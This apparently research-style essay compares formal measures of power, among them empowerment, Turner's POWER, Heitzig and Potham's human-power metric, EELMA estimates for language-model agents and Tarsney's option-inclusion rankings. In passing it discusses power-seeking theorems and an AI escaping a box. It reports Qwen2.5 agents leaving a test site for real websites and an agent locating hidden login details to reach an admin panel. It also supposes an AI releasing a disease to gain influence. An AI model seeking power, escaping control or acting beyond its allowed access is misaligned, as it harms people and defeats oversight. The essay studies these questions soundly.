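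Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the choice of *n* is also a problem. Suppose a ferry takes a passenger to whichever of two islands they choose every morning and back to the same port every evening. In the morning at the port, the passenger has 1 bit of empowerment looking one or three half-days ahead, but none looking two or four ahead. One solution, used in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), is to include the whole history instead of only the final state.

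But even this version gives equal weight to every distinguishable difference, however trivial. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four goals and three turns to act. One robot assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person use seven switches that affect nothing else. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives eight options a turn and 9 bits over three turns. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals for certain. The person can then reach one of the four goals on one of the three turns or never reach any, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. The person therefore scores more than twice as high with the first assistant.

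Power arguably includes outcomes the agent doesn't currently want, such as the settings of the switches, but there are so many of these outcomes that they can dominate an empowerment score. An ant colony that could put each of 100 grains of sand in either of two places would have 100 bits of empowerment from the sand alone, while a government that could only decide whether to flood the valley would have 1 bit. Humans would probably still score higher than ants, since they can move sand too, but most of their score would come from outcomes nobody cares about.

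### POWER

Turner and colleagues include goals explicitly. They define POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word, as the average value an agent could obtain over a range of possible goals. A goal is a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each state of the world. For an agent in state *s*:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards if it acts optimally. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent did not choose its starting state. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, so POWER is in units of reward.

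Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can settle in any of *k* states has a POWER of *k*/(*k* + 1).

S therefore has a POWER of about 0.667. N's best town is worth 0.8 on average and a random landing is worth 0.5, so N's POWER is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, slightly more than S's. The formula also solves the problem of the ferry passenger, because it averages over time. A patient passenger has a POWER of about 0.58, which is between the values for one option and two.

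An agent whose actions make no difference scores 0.5 here, so the useful part of the score is the amount above 0.5, which is 0.167 for S and 0.18 for N. The score also levels off as options are added. Going from two certain options to four adds 0.13, while going from 99 to 999 adds less than 0.01. An agent with a POWER of 0.8 is therefore not 20% more powerful, in any useful sense, than one with 0.667. All of these values depend on the assumed distribution of goals.

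Turner and colleagues created the definition to study what capable agents tend to do. They proved that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a dead player stays on one "game over" screen forever, while a live one can reach thousands of other states, so most goals give the player a reason to stay alive. The theorem applies to agents that act perfectly in simple models, and Turner and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that real AI systems will seek power.

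### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to protect and increase human power, so they need a measure of what people can actually achieve. They proposed one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and gave a fuller justification for it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The formula for one person is:

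power = log₂ Σ *C*ᵍ^ζ

The sum runs over all the person's possible goals. *C*ᵍ is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they pursued it, reduced for any delay, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. The unit is again the bit. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty, but no others, has log₂ *k* bits.

Suppose the travellers' goals are reaching each of the four towns, with an exponent of 2 and no reduction for delay. S can reach two towns with probability 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. N can reach each of the four with probability 0.7, which gives log₂(4 × 0.49), or about 0.97 bits, so S is now slightly ahead.

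The 2026 paper derives the formula from a list of requirements, or axioms. The table below shows what each group of them adds.

| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter. A better chance of attaining any goal means more power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. Unreachable goals add nothing. | Transform each probability in the same way, then add the results |
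| Moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | The transformation favours reliability |
| Delaying every goal equally never changes a ranking. | The transformation raises each probability to a power ζ greater than 1 |
| Power over two unconnected matters adds up. | Take the logarithm of the sum |

The last requirement is the easiest to accept. If you can choose any of four dinners (2 bits) and, independently, any of eight films (3 bits), you can bring about 32 combinations, which is 5 bits, the sum of the two.

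The axioms leave some matters open. Six further axioms about *C*ᵍ restrict how it can depend on what happens next but don't determine it completely. Heitzig and Potham use a discounted probability because it is the simplest function that qualifies, which they call a "pragmatic choice". They describe an exponent of 2 as natural because of symmetry. With four possible outcomes, a person who can choose freely among them has 2 bits, while an exponent of 2 gives −2 bits if the outcome is random whatever the person does. They interpret the negative value as nature having all the power.

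In the earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" and chose an exponent above 1 so that an AI system using the measure would try to reduce uncertainty in people's lives. The axioms therefore justify a formula that Heitzig and Potham had already chosen. There is nothing wrong with that, but anyone who doubts the formula should examine the axioms closely.

The requirement to favour reliability is the most doubtful. Suppose someone has to press one of two buttons, each of which produces its own result half the time and a shared third result the other half. If each result is a possible goal, this person has about −0.42 bits of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. Someone who will get one particular result whatever they do has 0 bits, so the measure ranks them higher even though only the person with the buttons has any influence over what happens. Empowerment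 (0.5 bits and 0) and POWER (0.58 and 0.5) both rank the two correctly. Favouring reliability is sensible in an AI assistant, which should prefer to give people dependable options, but less so in a measure of strategic power.

The measure can also count luck as power if goals overlap. If eight different goals will come true whatever a prisoner does, each has a probability of 1, and the prisoner scores 3 bits. The 2025 paper prevents this by defining the goals so that every possible course of events fulfils exactly one of them.

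### Why the rankings differ

The table compares the travellers with someone who always lands in a random town. The last column gives the share of N's flights that the wind would have to take over for N and S to tie.

| | S | N | Random town | N and S tie at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.64 bits | 0 bits | 25% |
| Heitzig and Potham, exponent 2 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | −2 bits | 39% |
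| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.680 | 0.5 | 44% |

The measures disagree because the wind lowers N's score by a different amount on each. For empowerment, a random landing is pure noise that hides where N was aiming, so N matches S only if the wind is fairly weak. The wind lowers N's POWER less, because a random landing still puts N in a town of average value, and occasionally in the best one. Heitzig and Potham's measure is in between, because squaring reduces each of N's probabilities from 0.7 to 0.49. At 40%, the wind is just strong enough to put N behind S on their measure, but not quite strong enough to do so on POWER.

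A slightly different exponent would also change the result. N and S tie at an exponent of about 1.94. N leads at 1.5 and falls to less than half a bit at 3. The ranking is too sensitive to support strong conclusions.

Which traveller is more powerful depends on the consequences of a miss. If each traveller must reach one particular town, and every town is equally likely to be the one, N succeeds 70% of the time and S 50%. If they must avoid one particular town, S always can, while N lands there 10% of the time.

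Larger differences should produce more agreement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure, using an exponent of 1. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of states. Agreement may well be lower in realistic environments, because every outcome in these simulations was also a possible goal, which ruled out cases like the useless switchboard.

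### What the agent can work out

A novice and a grandmaster playing from the same chess position against the same opponent have the same empowerment and the same POWER, because both measures describe the best that anyone could do with the available actions. This seriously limits their use for comparing agents of very different capability, since they leave out most of the difference between the agents.

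In a talk published under the username TurnTrout, Turner described a problem with measuring power by perfect play. If a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you, your POWER may still be high, because there could be a strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it, and a perfect agent would start with that. You have no way to find those twitches, so you are nearly powerless in the ordinary sense. Turner suggested replacing perfect play with what an algorithm of roughly human ability would achieve for each goal in the same situation.

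Someone in the audience asked how to tell which plans a person or an AI system could find, and Turner had no clear answer. Another asked whether an AI system that has thought of a good way to escape from a box already has the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that it largely does, if it knows the plan will work. An agent that plans well expects its power to stay about the same and sees it change only when something surprising happens.

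Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for limited ability because *C*ᵍ depends on a model of how the person would really behave. Suppose a lift with buttons for two floors works nine times out of ten, and then someone crosses the wires. A passenger who doesn't know this never reaches the intended floor. The passenger's empowerment stays at 0.9 bits. POWER also stays the same, because a perfectly informed passenger would press the other button. But the sum inside Heitzig and Potham's logarithm falls from 1.62 to 0.

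More options can also make a person less powerful on this measure. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With 19 options, they get what they want 53% of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they get it 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits, although their empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6. With an exponent of 2, a menu of 19 options gives this person the most power.

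This is the right approach for comparing people with AI systems, but it makes the measurement much harder. Empowerment and POWER need a model of the world. Heitzig and Potham's measure also needs a model of how the agent would pursue goals it may never have had. An error in that model can easily affect the result more than the choice of formula does.

### Estimates for language-model agents

One way to avoid modelling an agent's behaviour is to watch it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate what they call effective empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actual choice of action carries about later states:

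effective empowerment = average over states *s* of *I*(action; later state | *s*)

*I* is mutual information, which the original definition also uses and maximises, but here the agent's own behaviour determines the mix of actions. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely.

The difficulty with language models is that text can describe one situation in many ways, so a program that counts states would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. Song and colleagues' method, called EELMA, works roughly as follows:

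1. Record an agent working towards many different goals.
2. Use a language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar numbers.
3. Train a neural network to pick out the real later observation from a set of random ones, first from the current observation alone and then from the observation and the action together.
4. Measure how much knowing the action helps, and average this over the recordings.

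They tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the answer directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with the direct calculation. When they rephrased the observations, counting states gave typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

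Agents with more effective empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. Removing the instruction to reason step by step reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle, and performance also fell. Letting an agent remember its previous three steps raised its effective empowerment on the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

The results from more realistic tasks are mixed. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026, on WebArena, a set of mock websites. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with performance on three of the four sites (0.83 to 0.94). It had no clear relation to performance on the shopping site, probably because the agents could navigate well enough but were bad at reasoning about prices. For all the sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

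They also tried three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. On airline tasks, the method's scores were 0.59 for the smallest model, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.74 for the largest, which matched the order of their performance. On retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the order of the scores reversed. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands and got back many different error messages, which the method counted as influence over the environment.

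In another failure, Qwen2.5 did badly on WebArena's copy of Reddit but had a fairly high score, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site and went to real websites. Song and colleagues describe this as control that is irrelevant to the task. It is a poor sign of skill at the task, but a measure of power should still increase in this case, because an agent that can reach the whole internet can affect more than an agent that stays on a single site.

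Effective empowerment may therefore be more useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, although the program had no instruction to treat logging in as important. The negative figure comes from errors in the approximation. Most of the difference came from the password, as expected, since a username alone doesn't give access.

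However, this method can severely underestimate a highly capable agent. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, its choice of action carries no information beyond the situation itself, so its effective empowerment is zero. A chess program that always played the same winning move in a given position would score zero. Song and colleagues get sensible results because they give their agents many different goals, which makes the agents' actions vary. An AI system that pursued only one goal could transform the world and still score close to zero, so an evaluator would have to give it other goals first or estimate what it could do if it had them.

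### Optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure that does give credit for pursuing one goal well. List all the possible outcomes in order of the agent's preference, and find the share that are at least as good for the agent as what actually happened. Then:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent got, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. This measure deals well with the case of the ambitious ruler who was less satisfied than the villager. Very few possible histories give anyone two-thirds of a continent, so the ruler's partial success counts as many bits. The villager's good harvest counts as only one bit if it comes every other year.

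But the formula measures success, including success that comes from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million gets about 23 bits without any skill. To separate power from luck, we have to repeat the calculation over many attempts or goals and compare the average with what someone without influence would get. If every order of preference over the four towns is equally likely, S averages 1.40 bits, N averages 1.54 and someone who lands at random averages 0.85. N is ahead of S, as with POWER, because a miss may still land N somewhere fairly good.

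The result also depends on which outcomes are on the list and how finely it divides them. For example, adding a million slightly different disasters would make any outcome that isn't a disaster look like an achievement. The method is most useful when the list is obvious, as with the possible arrangements of a puzzle.

### Steering power

Weinstein-Raun, whose definition of strategically superhuman agents came up earlier, has suggested measuring an agent's "steering power" in bits per second. By some estimates, a person can take in, process and act on only about 10 to 50 bits of information a second. Rounding the world's population up to ten billion gives a limit for everyone together:

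50 bits per second × 10,000,000,000 people = 500 gigabits per second

This would be the limit even if everyone acted completely independently of one another. Weinstein-Raun hoped some version of the idea might lead to a rule, for example that humanity can't keep meaningful control if an AI system with different goals has more steering power than all humans combined.

The idea is appealing because it would give a definite threshold, but as it stands the number is a poor measure of control. A single high-speed network cable can carry 800 gigabits a second, which is more than the limit for all of humanity, without controlling anything.

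The deeper weakness is that one bit can start a vast process. A president deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack and a child deciding whether to turn on a lamp each make a 1-bit choice. Someone could also write a program that carries out the wishes of whoever presses a button, and then press it. If the program is capable enough, that one press could have more effect than everything else the person ever does. People already use machines, employees and institutions in this way, so the rate at which their bodies can produce information puts no useful limit on what they can bring about.

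Empowerment has the same weakness, because an agent's actions can't transmit more information than they contain. Someone who can make only one yes-or-no decision has at most 1 bit of empowerment, whether the decision is about a lamp or a war. A higher rate lets an agent make finer adjustments and respond sooner when something goes wrong, which helps in a fast-moving conflict but matters much less once the agent's first decision has settled the result.

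## Comparing agents that want different things

An ambitious agent can be less satisfied than a weaker one with modest goals, as with the ruler and the villager. A hermit who wants only a dry cave and enough to eat may get both, while a space company that could easily evict him fails for decades to build a city on Mars.

The hermit's satisfaction and the company's also have no common unit. Economists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and gambles with higher average numbers. These numbers describe only the agent's own choices. Multiplying all the hermit's numbers by a thousand would not change his choices, so it is meaningless to say that he has 50 units of satisfaction and the company has 30.

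### Why a scale from 0 to 1 does not help

An obvious fix is to give each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) uses a pair of choices in a proof that also show the problem with this. In an everyday version of these choices, a council will pick one of ten proposals for a vacant site by drawing from a hat that holds one ticket for each proposal. Vera may remove one ticket before the draw, while Tom may add two extra tickets for any one proposal.

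An easy-to-please resident would be delighted with any proposal except one, while a hard-to-please resident would want one particular proposal and have no use for the other nine. The table gives the average utility each could expect in each position.

| | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| No say in the draw | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Vera's position (remove one ticket) | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Tom's position (add two tickets) | 0.92 | 0.25 |

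On this scale, an easy-to-please resident with no say scores 0.90, while a hard-to-please resident with Tom's extra tickets scores only 0.25.

Two adjustments to the score still leave it dependent on what the agent wants as well as on what it can do. The first subtracts what each resident would get with no say. Tom's tickets are then worth 0.02 to the easy-to-please resident and 0.15 to the other, though the tickets are the same. The second also divides each resident's gain by the largest gain possible for that resident. Tom's tickets then score the same for both residents, at a sixth of the largest possible gain, but Vera's position gives the easy-to-please resident all of that gain and the other about 1% of it.

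Another problem is that the score depends on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. Suppose the space company values bankruptcy at 0, a city on Mars at 100 and its present position at 60, so it scores 0.6. Its directors realise that they could go to prison, which they value at −100. The company's score rises to 0.8, although it can't do anything new.

*Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* uses percentiles instead, in a variant of Yudkowsky's optimisation power. An agent scores −log₂ *q* bits if it does as well as picking at random from the best fraction *q* of the available actions. This is meant to make scores comparable between easy and difficult goals, since reaching the top 1% of actions should be about as hard for any goal.

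This is an improvement, but it fails when many outcomes tie. A hard-to-please resident who always gets the one right proposal is in the top tenth, which is 3.3 bits. An easy-to-please resident who always gets one of the nine good proposals could be counted in the top tenth, which is also 3.3 bits, or in the top nine-tenths, which is only 0.15 bits. The essay acknowledges the problem and suggests restricting the measure to goals for which choosing more strictly always gives a better result. But that excludes any goal that many different actions would fully satisfy, including the hermit's goals.

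### Comparing what each agent could achieve

Tarsney's own approach ignores what agents want and compares what they could bring about. He calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery. An agent in a given situation can choose among many lotteries by adopting different strategies, including ones that involve tossing a coin. By his simplest definition, A has at least as much power as B if every lottery open to B is also open to A.

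Tarsney applies this to situations that a single agent might reach, but it also works for two agents if we describe the outcomes without referring to who is choosing. For example, we would use "The hermit lives in the cave" rather than "I live in the cave", which would be a different outcome for each agent.

He then proves results about how an agent with unknown goals would choose between two positions. He assumes that the goals are equally likely to favour any outcome, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. The table gives his four definitions and the results.

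| Definition | A's position is more powerful than B's if | An agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A can choose every lottery B can, and others too | is more likely to choose A's position |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A can go further in every direction | is certain to choose A's position |
| Permuted inclusion | A's range would include B's, with some left over, if we swapped the names of some outcomes | is at least as likely to choose A's position |
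| Permuted interiority | B's range would lie strictly inside A's if we swapped some names | is more likely to choose A's position |

We can compare agents that can reach different outcomes by swapping the names of those outcomes. Suppose one traveller can reach either of two towns, and another can reach either of two different towns. Neither traveller's set of towns includes the other's, but swapping the towns' names makes the two sets equal.

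The result is weaker, though, because an extra option may be useless. Suppose Ann will get apples with probability 1/2, pears with probability 1/3 and plums with probability 1/6. Bill can choose between two lotteries, both of which give plums with probability 1/6. The first gives apples with probability 1/3 and pears with probability 1/2, and the second gives apples with probability 1/6 and pears with probability 2/3. If we swap the names of apples and pears, Bill has Ann's lottery and one more. But anyone who prefers apples to pears would rather be Ann, and anyone who prefers pears would rather be Bill.

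These definitions give sensible answers in some important cases. By doing nothing, a living agent could usually get whatever would happen after its death, so its range includes a dead agent's. Free information never shrinks an agent's range, because the agent can ignore it. More money or energy may expand the range in every direction, although Tarsney notes that this requires some idealisation.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that having more options is always better, because choosing takes time and neighbours with fewer options may resent the person who has more. These drawbacks are real, but it is better to count them as part of the outcome. If having more options angers the neighbours, the person who has them can't bring about "a quiet dinner with friendly neighbours". Someone with fewer options can, so the first person's range of achievable outcomes doesn't include all of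 the second's.

Inclusion is therefore a very demanding standard. It can't rank the two travellers from the last section: S, who can reliably reach two towns, and N, whose balloon can aim for any of four but often drifts. N can never be certain of reaching a chosen town, and S can never reach the other two. Inclusion does rank N above someone who lands in a random town, because N could choose a target at random. But it doesn't rank S above the random traveller, because anyone who hated both of S's towns would prefer a chance of reaching the other two.

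### Why no such ranking is complete

Tarsney proves that these gaps are unavoidable. If we know only what he assumes about an agent's goals, no ranking that compares every pair of positions can always correctly predict which of the two the agent is more likely to choose.

In the first table, an easy-to-please resident would rather have Vera's position than Tom's (1.00 against 0.92), because removing a ticket rules out the one bad proposal. A hard-to-please resident would rather have Tom's (0.25 against 0.11). An agent picked at random will therefore almost certainly choose Vera's position if nearly all agents are easy to please, and Tom's if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations treat the ten proposals alike, so both are consistent with complete ignorance about which proposal an agent wants. Whichever position a ranking puts first, it is wrong about one of these populations, and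 a tie is wrong about both.

A complete ranking is still possible. Tarsney mentions one that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability an agent could give that set. By this measure Tom scores 0.583, Vera 0.555 and someone with no say 0.5. Yet every easy-to-please resident would rather be Vera. Tom comes first because the measure gives more weight to his ability to promote one proposal than to her ability to block one, and that weighting is a judgment about goals.

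The gaps matter less as one agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so its range includes everyone else's. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in an agent's range only slightly affect how well it can do.

In the draw, if Vera could remove up to five tickets, she couldn't raise any proposal's chance above a fifth, while Tom can raise one to a quarter, so the two remain unranked. With six removals, she could keep Tom's favourite in the hat and remove six of the other nine at random. His favourite would then win a quarter of the time and each of the others a twelfth of the time, as if he had added his tickets. With six or more removals, she can therefore do anything he can, and with nine she can choose the winner.

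Tarsney concludes that rankings by power will be more informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest must give up some options to gain others. This seems right, and it also applies to people and states. Inclusion is most informative when inequality is extreme, but many of the comparisons people argue about are between agents that are good at different things.

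### Counting options

Counting the options open to each agent does give a complete ranking. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derive it from three axioms:

- **No choice:** any two sets with only one option give equal freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more freedom.

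Any two sets of the same size then tie. "Tea" ties with "coffee" by the first axiom, so "tea or milk" ties with "coffee or milk" by independence. "Milk" likewise ties with "water", so "coffee or milk" ties with "coffee or water". "Tea or milk" therefore ties with "coffee or water", and the argument extends to larger sets. Monotonicity and independence rank larger sets above smaller ones.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options "naive". *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) recounts their example of adding a red car to a set of ways to travel that already includes a blue one. Independence is the axiom to doubt, because a train and a blue car give equal freedom if each is the only option, but adding a red car seems to give much more freedom to someone who has the train than to someone who has the blue car.

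Counting nearly identical results as one can reverse a comparison. Suppose a decorator can paint each of three doors in either of two nearly identical whites, which makes eight possible results, and a builder can give the same house any of five layouts. The decorator has more options, by eight to five. If we treat the two whites as one colour, the builder has more, by five to one.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses a similar case against the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which also depend on how many states an agent can reach. In "Dreamland", an agent can move freely among a huge number of states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Thorstad argues that a sophisticated agent would regard the states as much the same, but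 that accepting this means no longer relying on the number of states.

POWER, the average value an agent could obtain over many possible goals, has the same problem. If every state's reward is independent and uniform, an agent that can settle in any of 99 sheep-counting states has a POWER of 0.99, while a government that can choose any of four policies has 0.8. If all the sheep-counting states must have the same reward, that agent's POWER falls to 0.5, the score of an agent with no choice. Its first score is so high because the independence assumption treats two sheep-counting states as being as different as two government policies.

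Basteck and Lojkine offer a partial solution, which is to treat two outcomes as the same for an agent if it would be indifferent between them whatever preferences it might have. They also give a reason to count the outcomes that remain distinct. If every strict order of preference is equally likely, an agent with more options can expect to do better. For example, if an agent ranks ten outcomes from 1 (best) to 10, the best of two available outcomes has an average rank of about 3.7, and the best of five has an average rank of about 1.8.

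But someone still has to decide which preferences are possible. A decorator might care very much about the difference between two shades of white. A fair comparison has to use the same list of outcomes for both sides, including outcomes that matter only to others. Counting the outcomes each agent can guarantee also ignores chance. Neither Vera nor Tom can guarantee any proposal, so both score zero.

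### Averaging over possible goals

Averaging over a goal distribution can handle both chance and similarity, provided that similar outcomes get similar utilities, so that trivial differences add little.

The answer then depends on the distribution of goals. Vera is ahead of Tom if all goals are easy to please, and Tom is ahead if all are hard to please. Both cases are plausible, since residents who mostly want to avoid an eyesore are easy to please, while residents who each have a pet project are hard to please. In a mixed population, Vera and Tom tie when five-eighths of the goals are easy to please. If the utility of each proposal is instead an independent random number between 0 and 1, Tom leads by 0.568 to 0.545.

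Averaging raises the problem of scale again, because it adds up utilities from different goals. Suppose the hard-to-please goals ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, perhaps because people with pet projects care more. Vera would then catch up only if about 94% of the goals were easy to please. Putting every goal on a scale from 0 to 1 means deciding that they all matter equally.

One response is to use the goals that agents are likely to have, rather than treating all rearrangements of an agent's goals alike. Thorstad supports this with an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the goals of a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit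 a crime.

This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting goals. It matters less for measuring power, because strategic power includes the ability to do things one doesn't want to do. Thorstad is able to rob the old lady even if he never would. Someone deciding whether to trust him should estimate his goals and his abilities separately, since a low probability of robbery could reflect either good character or physical weakness. But a measure of ability still has to weight the possible rearrangements, and weighting them equally is no more neutral than any other choice.

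It is best to try several distributions and report whether the ranking changes. It does for Vera and Tom, so it is more accurate to say that Vera has more power to prevent things and Tom has more power to promote them.

### Shares of flexible influence

People with very different goals often compete for the same things, such as money, land, energy and political support. We could therefore compare how much of this all-purpose influence each holds, rather than how satisfied they are. If the hermit inherited half the company's shares, the two sides would have equal influence over its money, even if he never used his half.

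Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out an assumption that would make such shares very informative. Under this assumption, for any strategy an AI system with its own goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would give them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from an argument about board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy too.

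*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives an example. Suppose humanity has 90% of all influence and an AI system has 10%. People could divide into nine groups, each with as much influence as the AI system, and each group could copy what the system does. On average every group would do as well as the AI system, so humanity would keep its 90%. If this kind of copying is possible, an agent's present share of influence is a forecast of its future share, whatever its goals are.

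Christiano explained in the comments that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. It can fail in several ways, with different implications for power.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that humans may not understand a subtle plan well enough to copy it. This is a difference in power, because two agents with equal resources are not equally powerful if only one of them can use those resources well.

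A strategy may also work only for agents with certain goals. An AI system might gain influence by releasing a disease that kills everyone, because it can survive without people and doesn't mind losing them. Humans could release the same disease but would gain nothing, so the AI system's advantage comes mainly from what each side would have left afterwards.

The available tools may serve some goals better than others. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* imagines an AI system that faithfully does whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. He wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be doing well. If the system is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he may give it more and more influence to make money, perhaps because competitors are doing the same, and his other values will lose out. *Impact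 measurement and value-neutrality verification* describes the ideal system as one that leaves the distribution of resources among different goals unchanged when people with all those goals have access to it.

Someone who wants profit and someone who wants a better world could have equal money and the same AI system but achieve very different amounts. In one sense they are equally powerful, because either could do what the other does by adopting the other's goal. But measuring their influence by their share of money would be a poor way to predict how much of the future each will shape.

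Goals also affect how fast influence grows. Carlsmith worries that "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake, may outcompete good ones. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2% of its wealth each year on improving its members' lives. After a century the second group has only about 13% of the total. It could have saved more, so its smaller share reflects how it chose to use its power rather than a weaker starting position.

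Shares of influence are most useful for comparing agents that can use the same resources in similar ways, such as two firms in one industry. They are less reliable when one side can follow strategies that the other can't understand or survive.

### Comparisons that survive every method

If A can do everything B can and more, without using more resources, we can compare their power without a common scale for their satisfaction, because A could do at least as well as B with any goal. A also ranks at least as high on the other measures. It has at least as many options, its average success is at least as high for every distribution of goals, and it could gain at least as much influence because it could produce the results of any strategy B might use. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) includes a similar principle among its axioms for measuring freedom and notes that variations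 are common in the literature.

Agents that choose badly are an exception. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person had less power with a menu of 100 options than with one of 19, because the longer menu led to more mistakes. The comparison is reliable only if A can find and carry out the plans that match B's.

Humans and ants come close to meeting this standard if the list of outcomes is fairly coarse. If the list includes the position of every grain of soil in a nest, no human group could reproduce everything a colony can do. If it includes only outcomes such as whether a field contains a nest, whether a crop survives or where a river runs, people can bring about nearly everything ants can, and ants can bring about very little of what people can.

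Fire ants are not an exception, even though Americans have failed to eradicate them. The ants can keep their species in Alabama for another ten years, but people can bring about the same outcome by leaving them alone. The failed campaign shows that people can't eradicate the ants, but it doesn't show that the ants can bring about their own eradication.

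## Measuring power when agents act on one another

Two flatmates share a thermostat with two settings, warm and cool. If we calculate each person's power as if the other were away, both can choose either setting, so each has 1 bit of empowerment over the temperature. But suppose Dana stays at home and resets the thermostat every time Eli leaves for work. Dana then has 1 bit and Eli has none. The separate calculations don't show this difference because each leaves out the other person.

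An agent's power score depends on what we assume the other agents do. Suppose a boatman is equally likely to want to go upstream or downstream. A lock-keeper usually leaves both gates open, but would close the upstream gate on seeing a boat approach it, and could close both. The boatman's chance of success is 1 if we assume both gates stay open as usual, 1/2 if we assume the lock-keeper closes the upstream gate when the boat approaches it, and 0 if we assume the lock-keeper closes both gates to stop every trip.

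If the boatman plans a single surprise trip, it is reasonable to assume that the lock-keeper carries on as usual. For a forecast of the next year, letting the lock-keeper respond works better, as in the repaired satisfaction test. Basteck and Lojkine also do this. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary the agent's own, and call the set of outcomes the agent could get a menu. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter's menu has two outcomes and any other voter's has one, so in a three-person committee that decides by majority, each member's menu averages 1.5 outcomes. Assuming a hostile lock-keeper gives the boatman's power against opposition, which the definition of strategic power includes.

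### POWER when others' strategies are fixed

POWER, the average value an agent could obtain over many possible goals, originally described an agent acting alone. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner mentored, extends it to several agents by holding the others' strategies fixed:

POWER of player *i* = average over *i*'s possible goals of the best expected reward *i* could get, given the other players' strategies

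Someone working on a team project has the most POWER if their teammates do whatever that person wants, and the least if the teammates sabotage everything. Usually the teammates have goals of their own, and that person's POWER is somewhere in between.

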